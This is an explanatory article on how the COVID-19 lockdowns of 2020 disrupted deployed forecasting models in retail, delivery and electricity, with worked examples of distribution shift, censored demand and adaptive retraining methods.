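# How the COVID-19 pandemic broke deployed prediction models

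## How prediction models worked in 2019 and what they assumed

A prediction model is a computer program that uses patterns in past records to estimate something a firm does not yet know, such as how much flour a shop will sell next week. By the end of 2019, companies used these models to set stock levels and prices, flag suspicious payments, decide who could borrow and choose what to show customers online. In March 2020, governments across much of the world ordered people to stay at home to slow the spread of COVID-19. Within days people changed what they bought, how they paid and whether they travelled, and models built on their earlier behaviour began to make mistakes. The evidence on how wrong the models were is uneven, because some firms and researchers published measurements while others gave anecdotes, and because an empty shelf in April 2020 could have resulted from a bad forecast,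 a shortage of goods or a manager's decision.

### From past records to an action

A deployed model is one whose outputs are used to make real decisions. *Understanding Training Efficiency of Deep Learning Recommendation Models at Scale* (Acun, Murphy and colleagues, 2020) describes the stages of this work at Facebook, where engineers prepare the data, train the model, and then use it to make live predictions.

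The training data consist of past cases. Each case has inputs, which are facts available at the moment of prediction, and an outcome, which the firm learned later. *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19* (Garg, Shukla and colleagues, 2021) describes an airline that used a model to price add-ons to a ticket. The inputs for each booking request included the number of days until departure, the length of the stay and the size of the group. The outcome was whether the customer bought the add-on. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the known outcomes closely.

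The training window is the period these cases come from. Some firms let it grow, so that each new version of the model trains on all the data on file. Others slide a window of fixed length forward. *Online Learning for Recommendations at Grubhub* (2021), from the American food-delivery company, describes a model with a sliding window that trains every day on the latest four days of data and is tested on the day after.

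That test uses held-out data, which are cases that engineers kept out of training. In forecasting, these cases must also come later in time than the training data. Zanotti (2025) describes the usual procedure in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*: engineers train a model on data up to some date, forecast the following weeks, compare the forecasts with what happened, then move the date forward and repeat. A good score means that the model would have worked in the recent past, but it is weak evidence that the model will keep working if conditions change abruptly after the last held-out day.

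Firms then retrain on a schedule that depends on cost and on how fast the subject changes. Acun and colleagues found that Facebook trained its news feed and search ranking models most often, and its translation and face detection models less often. At Grubhub, a typical run on 30 days of data took about three hours on a machine rented for $12 an hour, so one daily job cost roughly $1,080 a month. The routine is still in use. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a system that predicts how fast computing jobs will run on different hardware, with a nightly job that trains on the last 30 days of data and holds out the newest day.

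A decision rule turns a prediction into an action. For example, a shop might order the forecast amount plus a reserve, minus what is already on the shelf, and a bank might block any payment whose estimated chance of fraud exceeds a threshold. The reserve and the threshold reflect the costs of being wrong. Zanotti notes that forecasting too much leaves a retailer with excess stock and waste, especially of fresh food, while forecasting too little leads to empty shelves and lost sales. Staff can also change a model's output or the rule by hand, which is called an override.

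### The assumption, and two ways it can fail

These models work only if future cases resemble the cases in the training window. Garg and colleagues state this assumption for pricing models, where the data at the moment of sale should follow roughly the same distribution as the training data. Five years before the pandemic, Webb, Hyde and colleagues warned in *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) that most machine-learning systems analyse a batch of historical data, so the resulting model reflects the world of that time while the world goes on changing.

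A little notation helps to separate the ways in which the assumption fails. Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. P(X) describes how often each combination of inputs turns up, and P(Y|X) how likely each outcome is once the inputs are known. Together they describe everything that the training data can show about the two:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

Distribution shift is any difference in P(X, Y) between training and use, and it can enter through either factor.

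Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Retail Analytics in the New Normal* (Adulyasak, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from groceries. Before the pandemic, mostly tech-savvy city dwellers ordered food online, and afterwards a much broader public did. If a small-town pensioner who starts ordering online buys what a similar pensioner would have bought online a year earlier, only the mix of customers has changed. The model can still make poor predictions for these pensioners because its training data included few of them.

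Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same inputs now call for a different prediction. For example, Adulyasak and colleagues report that shoppers bought hand sanitiser at unprecedented prices during the first wave. Customers accepted prices in March 2020 that would have put them off in 2019, and more data from 2019 would not have helped a model predict this.

Researchers use the term "concept drift" differently. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, apply it to any change in the joint distribution P(X, Y), and *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives "virtual concept drift" as another name for covariate shift. The narrower sense, which excludes covariate shift, has a practical advantage, because a firm can spot covariate shift as soon as new inputs arrive but can confirm concept drift only once it knows the outcomes. This wait, called label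 delay, is less than a day for a shop counting its sales but may be many months for a lender waiting to learn whether a borrower repays. Garg and colleagues tried both kinds of detection on the airline's data. The method that scanned the inputs needed no pandemic data for training, while the one that looked for concept drift needed a good deal of it.

Whether a change counts as concept drift or covariate shift also depends on which inputs the model receives. Lu and colleagues point out that drift may come from hidden variables that nobody can measure directly. A retailer's records for 2019 had no column for whether the law allowed shops to open, because it always had. With such a column, part of what looked like concept drift in 2020 would have been covariate shift, because the column would have held a value that had never occurred before. The model would still have had no past cases from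 which to estimate the effect of a closure.

### Three measures of error

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a model ranks cases. Suppose a bank has 10 fraudulent payments and 1,000 honest ones, which makes 10,000 pairs of one fraudulent and one honest payment. AUC is the share of those pairs in which the model gives the fraudulent payment the higher score. Random guessing gives an AUC of about 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

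Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives a group of loans a 4% chance of default, about 4% of them should default. A model can rank loans well and still be badly calibrated. Halving every predicted probability doesn't change the AUC, but a lender who relied on the halved figures would set aside half the money needed.

For quantities, such as packs sold, a common measure is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. It expresses the gap between forecast and actual figure in each period as a percentage of the actual figure, ignoring whether the forecast was too high or too low, and averages these percentages over the periods. Because it divides by the actual figure, it can't be calculated for a period with no sales. It also treats errors in the two directions unequally, since a forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100%,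 when it is zero, while one that is too high can be wrong by any percentage.

### A four-week average meets a jump

A simple forecasting rule shows most of what went wrong in 2020. A shop that sells 100 packs of a product every week might forecast each week's demand as the average of the previous four weeks. If demand jumps to 300 and stays there, the forecast for the first week is still 100. The forecast for the second week is 150, because the average covers three old weeks and one new one, and it doesn't reach 300 until the fifth week. When demand later drops back to 100, the forecast is too high for four weeks.

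| Week after the change | Forecast after the rise (demand 300) | Packs short | Forecast after the fall (demand 100) | Packs too many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| 2 | 150 | 150 | 250 | 150 |
| 3 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 4 | 250 | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| 5 | 300 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | | 500 | | 500 |

The rule forecasts 500 packs too few when sales surge and 500 too many when they collapse. MAPE over the four bad weeks is about 42% for the surge and 125% for the collapse. Percentage errors from the spring of 2020 therefore need careful interpretation, since the same error in packs is a much larger percentage when sales collapse than when they surge.

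In general, when weekly demand jumps by J packs, an n-week average falls short by a total of J × (n + 1) / 2 packs. A one-week window would have been only 200 packs short, and an eight-week window 900. But when weekly demand fluctuates at random around a steady level, a one-week window makes errors about 26% larger than a four-week window does. A firm that tuned its window on the calm data of the 2010s therefore had good reason to choose a longer one.

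The table also makes the rule look better than it is, because it assumes that the shop knows demand was 300, but tills record only sales. If the shop stocks only the 100 packs it forecast, it sells 100, records 100 and forecasts 100 again, so it is 200 packs short every week for as long as the surge lasts. Forecasters call the unrecorded part of demand censored demand. The problem does not arise when demand falls, because every customer who wants a pack finds one.

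### Why slow change did little harm

Suppose instead that demand climbs from 100 to 300 by one pack a week, over almost four years. The four-week average is then about 2.5 packs below demand each week. The shortfall still totals 500 packs, but a reserve of three packs is enough to cover it in any given week.

Zanotti tested several types of model on more than 28,000 series of daily product sales at Walmart stores from 2011 to 2016, varying the interval between retrainings from a week to a year. With no retraining during the test year, most models lost less than 5% of their accuracy. Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about three quarters. The models probably held up partly because their inputs included recent sales and rolling averages, which let forecasts follow the level of demand even while the models' parameters stayed the same. Calendar and holiday inputs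 accounted for regular variation over the year. Zanotti attributes the result to stable demand in these data and notes that this assumption may not hold elsewhere. Stable demand is a good explanation for why infrequent retraining looked sensible before 2020, but it doesn't show how the same models would perform after a sudden change.

### March 2020

The first lockdown began in Wuhan, China, on 23 January 2020, according to a Johns Hopkins timeline carried by WINK News (2020). Northern Italy locked down on 8 March and the rest of the country soon after, followed by Spain on 14 March and France on 17 March, according to The Scoop (2020). The World Health Organization had declared a pandemic on 11 March. In Britain, many shops stopped trading from 23 March. Lockdowns varied in strictness; BBC News' *Coronavirus* (2020) used the word for restrictions on all non-essential movement within a country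 or region. The BBC reported that by the last week of March, air traffic worldwide was 63% below the same week of 2019.

Spending changed just as abruptly. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays* (2020) shows that American consumer spending grew by 0.4%, 0.4% and 0.2% in the three months to February, then fell by 6.9% in March and 13.6% in April. That left it almost a fifth below its February level. Each fall was the steepest at the time in records going back to 1959, according to PBS's *COVID-19 sinks consumer spending 13.6% in April* (2020).

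These changes differed from ordinary drift partly in their speed. Martin (2020), in *Shopping may never be the same again*, an article for Britain's statistics office, calculated that the online share of retail spending took seven years to rise from 9% to 19%, and then four months to reach 33%. Martin notes that part of the last rise came from a fall in total spending, but a model that used the online share as an input received the new values whatever their cause. Scheduled retraining could not keep up. A model retrained a week into lockdown on two years of daily sales had only seven days of lockdown data, less than 1% of the total. If last week's sales were an input, its forecasts might move part of the way towards the new level.

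The size of the changes was a separate problem. Many of the strongest retail models combine decision trees, which predict by averaging past outcomes. Unless engineers rescale the data, such a model can hardly forecast sales outside the range in its training data.

The changes also came all at once. According to the Office for National Statistics, sales volumes at British food stores rose 10.1% in March, while those at clothing stores fell 34.9% in March and another 50.2% in April. Fuel sales halved in April. In the airline's bookings, Garg and colleagues found a significant shift in all five inputs they examined. When one input becomes unreliable, the others can often keep a prediction roughly right, but here they could not.

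When demand for many products changes at once, large firms also lose the protection they normally get from forecast errors cancelling out. Suppose a warehouse stocks 100 products, with a typical forecast error of 10 packs on each. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel, and the typical error on the whole order is about 100 packs. But if panic buying pushes demand for every product 10 packs above its forecast, the errors add up and the order is 1,000 packs short.

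## March to May 2020: grocery, retail and delivery forecasts

Shoppers' new habits appeared almost at once in their online searches. In late February 2020, pandemic products filled Amazon's top ten searches in several countries in less than a week. Searches peaked first in Italy, then in Spain, France, Canada and the United States. In the week of 12 to 18 April, the ten most common searches on Amazon.com were all for masks, toilet paper, paper towels, hand sanitiser or disinfectant, instead of the usual phone cases, phone chargers and Lego. These lists come from Will Douglas Heaven's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models* (MIT Technology Review, May 2020).

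Nozzle, a London consultancy that helps Amazon sellers with advertising, charted this shift, but its chart measures searches, not forecast errors. Heaven's accounts of the failures came from people who sell AI systems or advice about them. Pactera Edge, a consultancy, said that automation was "in tailspin". Its vice-president Rajeev Sharma described a supplier of sauces in India whose stock system broke down when bulk orders came in, and mentioned trouble at an investment adviser and a streaming service. Heaven names none of these three firms and gives no error figures. Featurespace, which sells fraud detection, reported that its models had mostly held up. The accounts are plausible, but each suited the business of the firm that gave it, and they can't show how common or how large such failures were.

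Figures are available for two American delivery companies, Instacart and DoorDash.

### Instacart and the empty shelf

Instacart sends workers, whom it calls shoppers, to collect groceries from other companies' stores. It doesn't control the stock, so it has to estimate what is on the shelves. *How Instacart Modernized the Prediction of Real Time Availability* describes a model that gives every product in every store a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that a shopper will find it there. Shoppers record the outcome by scanning the item into the cart or marking it "not found".

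Instacart's predictions became increasingly inaccurate in mid-March 2020, according to the Fortune article *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020). The company's metric for how many items shoppers found at a store fell from 93% to 61%. If this metric was the percentage of ordered items that shoppers found, a customer who ordered 20 items went from missing one or two of them to missing about eight.

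Some later accounts give the 61% found rate as the model's accuracy, but the two are different. If a model scores 100 items at 0.61 each and shoppers find 61 of them, the model is perfectly calibrated even though the found rate is only 61%. Empty shelves can lower the found rate without any error in the model, and so can customers who all want the same few scarce products. Instacart's engineers did take the fall as a sign that the model needed retraining, because its training data came from a time when people bought toilet paper only occasionally. How much of the fall came from the model is unknown.

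Instacart's engineers cut the training window from several weeks to at most ten days. Sharath Rao, the company's machine learning director, described this as a trade-off between the volume of data and its freshness. The engineers also began scoring items every hour instead of every three hours. Scoring runs the existing model on the latest inputs, so doing it more often let the app react sooner when something sold out, without changing the model. The benefit was limited because, by Instacart's account, shoppers' reports took several hours to reach the system. Finally, the engineers readjusted the settings that govern how the model trains.

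By early June the metric had recovered to about 85%. The repairs probably helped, but suppliers also had almost three months to refill the shelves, and Instacart published no comparison with an unrepaired model.

### Changing the threshold

Besides retraining the model, the company could adjust the score an item must exceed for the app to offer it. Raising this threshold increases the found rate, so fewer customers are disappointed, but it reduces the selection because the app also hides some items that are on the shelf.

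Suppose a store has 600 items with a score of 0.95 and 300 with a score of 0.80. Customers order all of them equally often, and the scores are accurate. A threshold of 0.75 lists all 900 items and gives a found rate of 90%. Panic buying then cuts the true chances to 0.80 and 0.40 while the scores stay the same, and the found rate falls to 67%. If the engineers raise the threshold to 0.90, the found rate rises to 80% immediately, but the app loses the 300 riskier items, about 120 of which shoppers would have found.

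*How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic* explains why changing the threshold is faster than retraining the model. A model needs many new observations before its scores change, but the threshold is a single number in the decision rule. Changing it can restore the balance while the model adjusts to the new data.

The method works only if the ranking of items stays roughly the same after the shock. In the example, the scores were badly calibrated after the change, but higher-scoring items were still more likely to be in stock. Toilet paper was a harder case because it had nearly always been in stock and then became one of the scarcest products. A higher threshold for the whole store would have kept it on the list and removed slow-selling goods that nobody was hoarding. Instacart's system allows separate thresholds by retailer, location and category, which would let engineers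 raise the threshold for paper goods alone. The company doesn't say when it introduced this system, and Vanian's June 2020 list of repairs doesn't include it, so it may not have contributed to the recovery to 85%.

Instacart had a commercial reason to favour the found rate over selection. It had learned that customers whose orders arrived complete were twice as likely to order again as those with a low found rate. The effect was stronger for new customers, and the pandemic brought in many of them.

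### DoorDash and the missing drivers

DoorDash, which delivers restaurant meals, needs to know how many drivers each area will require. *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19* (Cai, 2020) describes a model that forecasts orders for each region in each half-hour. The company uses the forecasts to offer extra pay and to tell drivers in advance that an area will be busy. Food arrives late if the forecast is too low, and drivers wait without orders if it is too high.

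The model began to underpredict severely when restaurants closed their dining rooms. The size of the jump in orders is enough to explain the error. Cai, who worked on the retraining as a summer intern, attributes it to DoorDash's models having learned that people tend to eat out in the warmer months from March to May. That can't be the whole explanation, because this model trained on only eight weeks of data, too little to learn a seasonal pattern. The model later recovered somewhat without retraining, probably because its inputs included demand on recent days.

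The forecast was deliberately lopsided. DoorDash wanted a chosen percentile of demand, meaning a level that demand would stay below in a given share of cases. Engineers get such a forecast by penalising errors differently in the two directions. If y is actual demand, ŷ the forecast and θ the chosen percentile written as a fraction, the standard loss is:

- θ × (y − ŷ) when the forecast is too low
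- (1 − θ) × (ŷ − y) when the forecast is too high

With θ = 0.8, the loss is 8 points for a forecast 10 orders too low and 2 points for one 10 orders too high. Raising the forecast by one order reduces the loss by θ when demand turns out higher and increases it by 1 − θ when demand turns out lower. The two effects balance when demand falls below the forecast in 80% of cases, so training pushes the forecast towards that level. Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's forecasting algorithm* describes the same kind of loss in Amazon's forecasts and recommends it wherever forecasting too high and too low have different costs, as in buying stock.

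The formula in Cai's post swaps the two weights. A model trained with the formula as written would forecast the 20th percentile instead of the 80th, and DoorDash would have had too few drivers four times out of five. The error is probably only in the post, because Cai built the model with LightGBM, a software library whose built-in version of the loss has the weights in the standard order.

Several of the changes Cai tried next failed. Using fewer cases from before the pandemic, or fewer from its chaotic first weeks, made no difference or made the forecasts worse. Removing holidays had almost no effect. The inputs that recorded past demand seemed to inflate the forecasts, but removing some of them made the forecasts worse. Extending the training window from eight weeks to a year helped significantly, as did replacing the date with the day of the week and the clock time with the distance from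 the nearest mealtime.

DoorDash compared the new model with the old one over three weeks. Each day, it calculated the share of orders that fell in regions and half-hours where the forecast had been too high, and it wanted this share to stay within a target range. The new model was in the range 95% of the time and the old one 67%. These percentages match 20 and 14 days out of 21, so the difference may be only six days. The measure also counts the direction of each error but not its size. Still, the new model's results varied much less (a reported variance of 2.8%, against 7.9%), which supports the conclusion that it was better. The test can't show how much of the gain came from the longer window, because the new model combined all the successful changes. When Cai wrote, DoorDash was sending half of its prediction traffic to the new model and had not yet confirmed the effect on the business.

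### Why one window shrank and the other grew

Instacart shortened its training window and DoorDash lengthened its own, and both reported improvement. Their models needed different things from old data.

By late March, an Instacart shopper's report from February that toilet paper was on the shelf was misleading. Instacart could discard old reports because it received many new ones every day. Ten days of reports still gave it plenty of training data, at least for popular products.

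Like Zanotti's Walmart models, DoorDash's model already received recent demand as an input, so its forecasts could follow the new level of orders even when most of its training data was old. The model had to learn from training how recent demand relates to demand in the next half-hour, including how a Friday evening differs from a Tuesday lunchtime. A year of data provides 52 Fridays to learn this from, compared with only eight in eight weeks of data.

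The timing of each repair also mattered. Instacart acted while shelves were emptying, whereas DoorDash retrained in the summer, when an eight-week window contained only pandemic weeks. Cai found that models trained on pandemic data tended to forecast well above recent demand, because orders had kept growing throughout that period. Using a year of data may have corrected this by including calmer months. This explanation fits Cai's failed attempts to remove some of the older cases, but neither company published a test that isolates the effect.

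Instacart later combined long and short windows of data in one system. One part estimates an item's usual availability from 7 to 180 days of reports, using the most recent and local data that give a large enough sample. A week of data may be enough for bananas in a busy store, while a rarely bought spice may need six months of reports from the whole country. Another part estimates how far the item's availability has departed from its usual level over the past half-day to 30 days, and a third reacts to the latest report.

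### Demand that the tills missed

A shop's sales records are a worse guide to demand than either company's data, because they omit what customers wanted but couldn't buy (censored demand). Suppose customers normally want 100 packs of a product a day and now want 300. If the shop still receives only 100 packs a day, it records sales of 100, and on a day with no delivery it records none.

| Day | Packs wanted | Packs on the shelf | Sales recorded |
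|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Tuesday | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 300 | 67 | 67 |

A model trained on these records will estimate that demand has fallen from 100 to 67, when it has tripled. The records also make the error statistics misleading. A forecast of 100 for Monday has a measured error of zero because it matches recorded sales, although it is 67% below what customers wanted. A retailer with many empty shelves could therefore report good forecast accuracy in the worst weeks of the crisis.

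Knowing when a product sold out helps retailers estimate the missing demand. If Monday's 100 packs sold out a third of the way through opening hours, and customers came at a steady rate, about 300 would have sold with enough stock. Adulyasak and colleagues recommend combining such rates of sale with a model of how customers choose between products. The model is necessary because someone who can't find one brand may buy another, whose sales then overstate the demand for it. Fildes, Kolassa and Ma conclude in *Post-script*, a September 2021 update to their review of retail forecasting, that retailers had to mark as uninformative both the zeros from empty shelves and the panic purchases that led up to them.

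Online shops can also track searches that don't lead to a purchase. *Disruption in the Chinese E-Commerce During COVID-19* (Yuan, Guan et al., 2020) examined logs from Beidian, a Chinese shopping platform, from January 2019 to April 2020. Searches and purchases moved roughly together for mixed nuts, but for face masks, purchases dropped as supplies ran down while searches stayed high. This gap is direct evidence of censored demand, though the exact amount is uncertain because a person who can't find a mask may search repeatedly.

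Yuan and colleagues therefore forecast searches instead of sales, and gave some of their models the daily number of newly confirmed COVID-19 cases. Their error measure gives extra weight to large misses and is scaled so that products can be compared. For one standard type of model, adding case counts cut the error for masks by about a third (from 0.718 to 0.468) and for hand sanitiser by about half, but made forecasts for daily necessities slightly worse. The gains suggest that part of the change was predictable once a model had an input related to its cause. But the researchers trained the models on the first three-quarters of January to March 2020 and tested them on the last quarter. The models had already seen the January surge, so the test doesn't show that they could have anticipated it.

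### Panic buying

The surge came partly from people stocking up. McGill Delve's *How AI can tame pandemic panic buying* reports that, in one study's retail data, sales in the most affected categories doubled and sometimes tripled from about mid-March. O'Connell, de Paula and Smith (2021), in *Preparing for a pandemic*, used British households' purchase records and found large increases in demand for storable goods in the days before lockdown. Most of the increase came from more households than usual buying these goods. The average quantity per trip rose only a little, so the people with trolleys full of toilet paper shown in news coverage explain little of the rise. Demand rose in all social groups, and most among wealthier households.

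If 100 households normally buy one pack each and 280 now do, a limit of two packs per customer changes almost nothing. O'Connell and colleagues conclude that the limits shops introduced after the spike were unlikely to prevent empty shelves. Adulyasak and colleagues are more hopeful about limits, provided that a shop detects the surge and acts while it still has stock. They cite a study in which a data-driven tool could raise access to essential products by about 57% during strong panic buying. Acting early leaves more stock to share out, but even an early limit achieves little if most customers are buying a normal amount, unless the shop sets it very low.

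Stocking up also reduces later sales, since a household with three months of toilet paper in the cupboard has no reason to buy more in April. In The Verge's *The algorithms big companies use to manage their supply chains don't work during pandemics* (April 2020), Joel Beal, a co-founder of the analytics company Alloy, described a manufacturer whose sales at a large retailer rose 40% in March. The retailer then placed a huge order for April, but the manufacturer could see that demand had already collapsed and warned the retailer, which cut the order. Beal named neither firm and his company sells analytics, so this is an anecdote, but forecasting from a four-week average would have led to the same mistake.

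### Bad forecasts and real shortages

Many shelves would have been empty even if forecasts had been perfect from the first day of the surge. In March 2020 the chief executive of the poultry producer Perdue Farms said its plants had been packing chicken in corrugated boxes for restaurants and now had to pack it in trays for supermarkets. The company expected to need two to three weeks to meet grocers' demand, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020), so even a supermarket that had ordered the right amount of chicken would have had to wait.

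The British online grocer Ocado ran out of capacity. Fortune reported that visits to its website at one point reached 100 times the normal rate, while its British grocery sales in March were a little over 20% higher than a year earlier. Visits exaggerate demand, because people who can't get a delivery slot come back and try again. But Ocado apologised to customers in early April and put demand at "several times our current capacity", according to Warehouse Automation's *Ocado Solutions CEO discusses approach to pandemic and beyond* (2020). The 20% increase therefore reflects the limits of its warehouses and vans more than what people wanted, and a model trained on those sales would have badly underestimated demand.

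Ocado avoided Instacart's difficulty. It picks orders from its own warehouses and has its own stock records, so it has much less need to guess what is on the shelf. In McKinsey's *Meeting rising online demand*, Ocado's retail chief Melanie Smith put order accuracy at about 98% during the pandemic. Ocado reported this figure itself and may measure accuracy differently from Instacart. Even so, the contrast suggests that part of Instacart's trouble came from missing stock data, which better modelling could only partly replace.

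A supply chain manager at Walmart told The Verge anonymously that the program that recommends order sizes was changing its recommendations more often, and that staff were checking them more often. The manager gave no error figures.

Amazon has published more about its systems, though mostly about capacity. *How peak events like Prime Day helped Amazon navigate the pandemic* (2022) describes a tool that helps decide which stock to carry when there isn't room for everything. Amazon's scientists used it in perhaps two countries for eight weeks a year before 2020, and in perhaps a dozen countries all year round during the pandemic. The company also changed its inventory software to favour goods that customers needed quickly, such as baby food, over those that could wait, such as camera lenses. According to Amazon Science's *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems*, lack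 of space also led Amazon to limit how much independent sellers could restock. An item could therefore be missing from the site because of a deliberate limit rather than a forecasting error. In its accounts, Amazon concedes that the effect of COVID-19 on demand for clothes to wear at home was nearly impossible to foresee, but it doesn't give the size of its forecast errors in the spring of 2020.

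Automated planning seems to have helped JD.com, a large Chinese retailer. Adulyasak and colleagues cite research finding that AI-based planning raised the share of essential products in stock there by 50% in February 2020. They don't give the starting level, so the size of the gain is unclear.

Well over a year later, Fildes and colleagues searched for published studies of how COVID-19 affected forecasting at individual retailers and found none. They suspected that the retailers' forecasters had been too busy to work with academics. They also reported that planners had replaced the models' forecasts with their own judgment for many products in the first phase of the pandemic.

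## Lockdown electricity forecasts and how they were repaired

Errors in electricity forecasts are easy to check, unlike those of retailers, which published almost nothing about their forecast errors in 2020. Meters record electricity demand continuously, and grid operators such as France's RTE publish the figures, so researchers can rerun a model day by day through the lockdown and compare several ways of repairing it on the same data.

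Electricity storage is limited, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers use at each moment, and operators plan much of this production a day ahead. In the spring of 2020, electricity demand fell by more than 20% in countries such as Spain and Italy, as Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues reported in *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (2022).

### Temperature, calendar and recent load

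A day-ahead electricity forecast combines temperature, the calendar and recent load. Temperature matters a great deal in France because many people there heat with electricity. The calendar matters because electricity use rises and falls with work. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models for Adaptive Probabilistic Electricity Load* (De Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey, 2026) shows that the French use less electricity on Saturdays than on weekdays, less still on Sundays, and noticeably less in August. Recent load helps account for variation that the weather and the calendar don't explain.

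*Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) uses a generalised additive model, which estimates a separate effect for each input and adds the effects up. All three researchers worked at EDF, the main French electricity provider, which relies on this type of model. The inputs included temperature, day of the week, time of year, and the load one day and one week earlier. The researchers trained 48 versions, one for each half-hour of the day, on data from 2012 to August 2019.

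During lockdown, with offices and non-essential businesses closed, the daily load curve in France and Italy resembled that of an ordinary Saturday, whatever the day. People who no longer commuted could also get up later, which may explain part of the resemblance. This was concept drift, because the same inputs, such as a mild Tuesday in March, now meant lower demand than they had a year earlier.

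Using recent load as an input protected the forecasts less than one might expect, because the model had learned that load jumps between Sunday and Monday and kept adding this jump after Mondays had become much like Sundays. When Obst and colleagues readjusted the whole model to lockdown data, only the coefficients on earlier load changed much. The coefficient linking Monday's load to Sunday's fell sharply, while the one linking Saturday's to Friday's rose because Friday's load was no longer much higher than Saturday's.

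The unadapted model's mean absolute percentage error was 1.39% from September 2019 to mid-March 2020. It rose to 4.83% in the month from 16 March, then fell to 3.12% between 16 April and 7 June. EDF's experts had to correct its forecasts by hand in the first weeks of lockdown. A model that used only past load lost less accuracy, with its error rising from 4.10% to 5.44%, but it had been much less accurate before lockdown.

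### The adaptive method

The main repair lets the importance of each effect change while keeping its shape. The model still assumes that cold weather raises load along the same curve, for example, but it can make the whole curve steeper or flatter. The method has five steps:

1. Fit the additive model to past data and freeze its effects, f₁, f₂ and so on.
2. Write the load as a weighted sum of these effects, θ₀ + θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + …, plus random noise with variance σ².
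3. Assume that the weights follow a random walk, so that each day's weight equals the previous day's plus a random step with variance Q.
4. Forecast the load with the current estimates of the weights.
5. Once the actual load is known, use a Kalman filter to correct the weights, then return to step 4.

The Kalman filter is a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy observations. For a single weight θ with effect f, its correction is:

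- new θ = old θ + K × (actual load − forecast load)
- K = P × f / (P × f² + σ²)
- new P = P − K × f × P + Q

P is the variance that measures the filter's uncertainty about the weight. The larger P is compared with the noise, the more of a forecast error the filter treats as error in the weight rather than chance, and the larger the correction it makes. Each observation reduces P, and adding Q increases it again, so a filter with a larger Q keeps making larger corrections.

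Suppose the model's only effect is a constant, so its one weight is the level of demand, and the filter corrects that weight once a day. The table compares two values of Q after demand suddenly falls by 10 gigawatts (GW).

| | Small Q (σ²/90) | Large Q (σ²/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each error corrected | 10% | 50% |
| Average error left after one day | 9 GW | 5 GW |
| Average error left after seven days | 4.8 GW | 0.08 GW |
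| Extra forecast error when demand is steady | 3% | 15% |

The last row compares each filter's typical error with the unavoidable noise. The filter with the large Q recovers from the fall within days, but in calm periods it adjusts more to noise. Choosing the length of a moving average involves the same trade-off. *AutoML Algorithms for Online Generalized Additive Model Selection* (2025) treats Q as a crucial setting that forecasters have to choose before running the filter.

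### What each repair gained

Obst and colleagues tried several values of Q. They also tried fine-tuning, which starts from the old model and adjusts all its coefficients a little to fit the new data.

| MAPE | Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, Q = 0 | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Kalman filter, Q fitted to earlier years | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
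| The same, with a large Q on one day | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning on French data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Adjustment from Italy only | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Adjustment from Italy, then fine-tuning | – | 2.81% | 1.72% |
| Weighted combination of models | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

With Q at zero, the filter treats the true weights as constant and gives every past day equal importance, so a few weeks of lockdown had almost no effect. Fitting Q to earlier years cut the first month's error from 4.81% to 3.66%, but the filter still adapted too slowly because those years had been calm. Raising Q for a single day at the start of lockdown cut the error further, to 2.73%, because it let the filter make large corrections immediately. Someone had to supply the date, which was easy when a government had announced it.

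The combination gives more weight to models that have recently improved its forecasts. One model in the combination treated every day as a Saturday. On its own, that model had an error of 6.09% in the first month. But its forecasts were too low while the others' were too high, so including it cut the combination's error from 3.01% to 2.54%, which was still twice the error before lockdown.

The repairs are probably a little less effective than these results suggest. The researchers ran the comparison afterwards, when they already knew that lockdown days resembled Saturdays. They also used measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts, which lowers the errors of all the models.

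### Borrowing from Italy

A filter can correct a model only after the model has made an error, so it doesn't help on the first day of a lockdown. Italy's national lockdown began a week before France's, so Obst and colleagues used Italian data to adjust a French model. They fine-tuned an Italian model on data from 28 February onwards, scaled the changes in its coefficients by the ratio of French to Italian load, and added them to the French model's coefficients.

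On 16 and 17 March, the adjusted model had a root mean squared error (RMSE, an average that gives large misses extra weight) of 1,984 megawatts (MW), compared with 3,005 MW for the unadapted model and 2,674 MW for the Kalman filter with the one-day increase in Q. Two days are a small sample, but French data could help least on those days. The advantage soon disappeared. Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and from mid-April the Italian adjustment alone had about twice the error of the unadapted model. Once the researchers also fine-tuned on French data, starting from the Italian adjustment made almost no difference to the average error over the first month.

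*Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) describes a model that used data on people's movements and transferred learned patterns between regions of the United States and Europe. In simulations, its errors were less than a third of those of conventional methods.

### Choosing the memory automatically

In *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, Wang, Goude and Yao (2026) returned to the French lockdown with a method that does not need to be given the lockdown's date. It corrects the forecasts of seven models in 16 ways, each with a different length of memory, and gives more weight to the forecasts that have been more accurate. In hindsight, the best single memory length was about 1,000 days before lockdown, about 44 days during it and more than 3,000 days afterwards. A memory length tuned on 2019 data would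 therefore have been far too long for April 2020.

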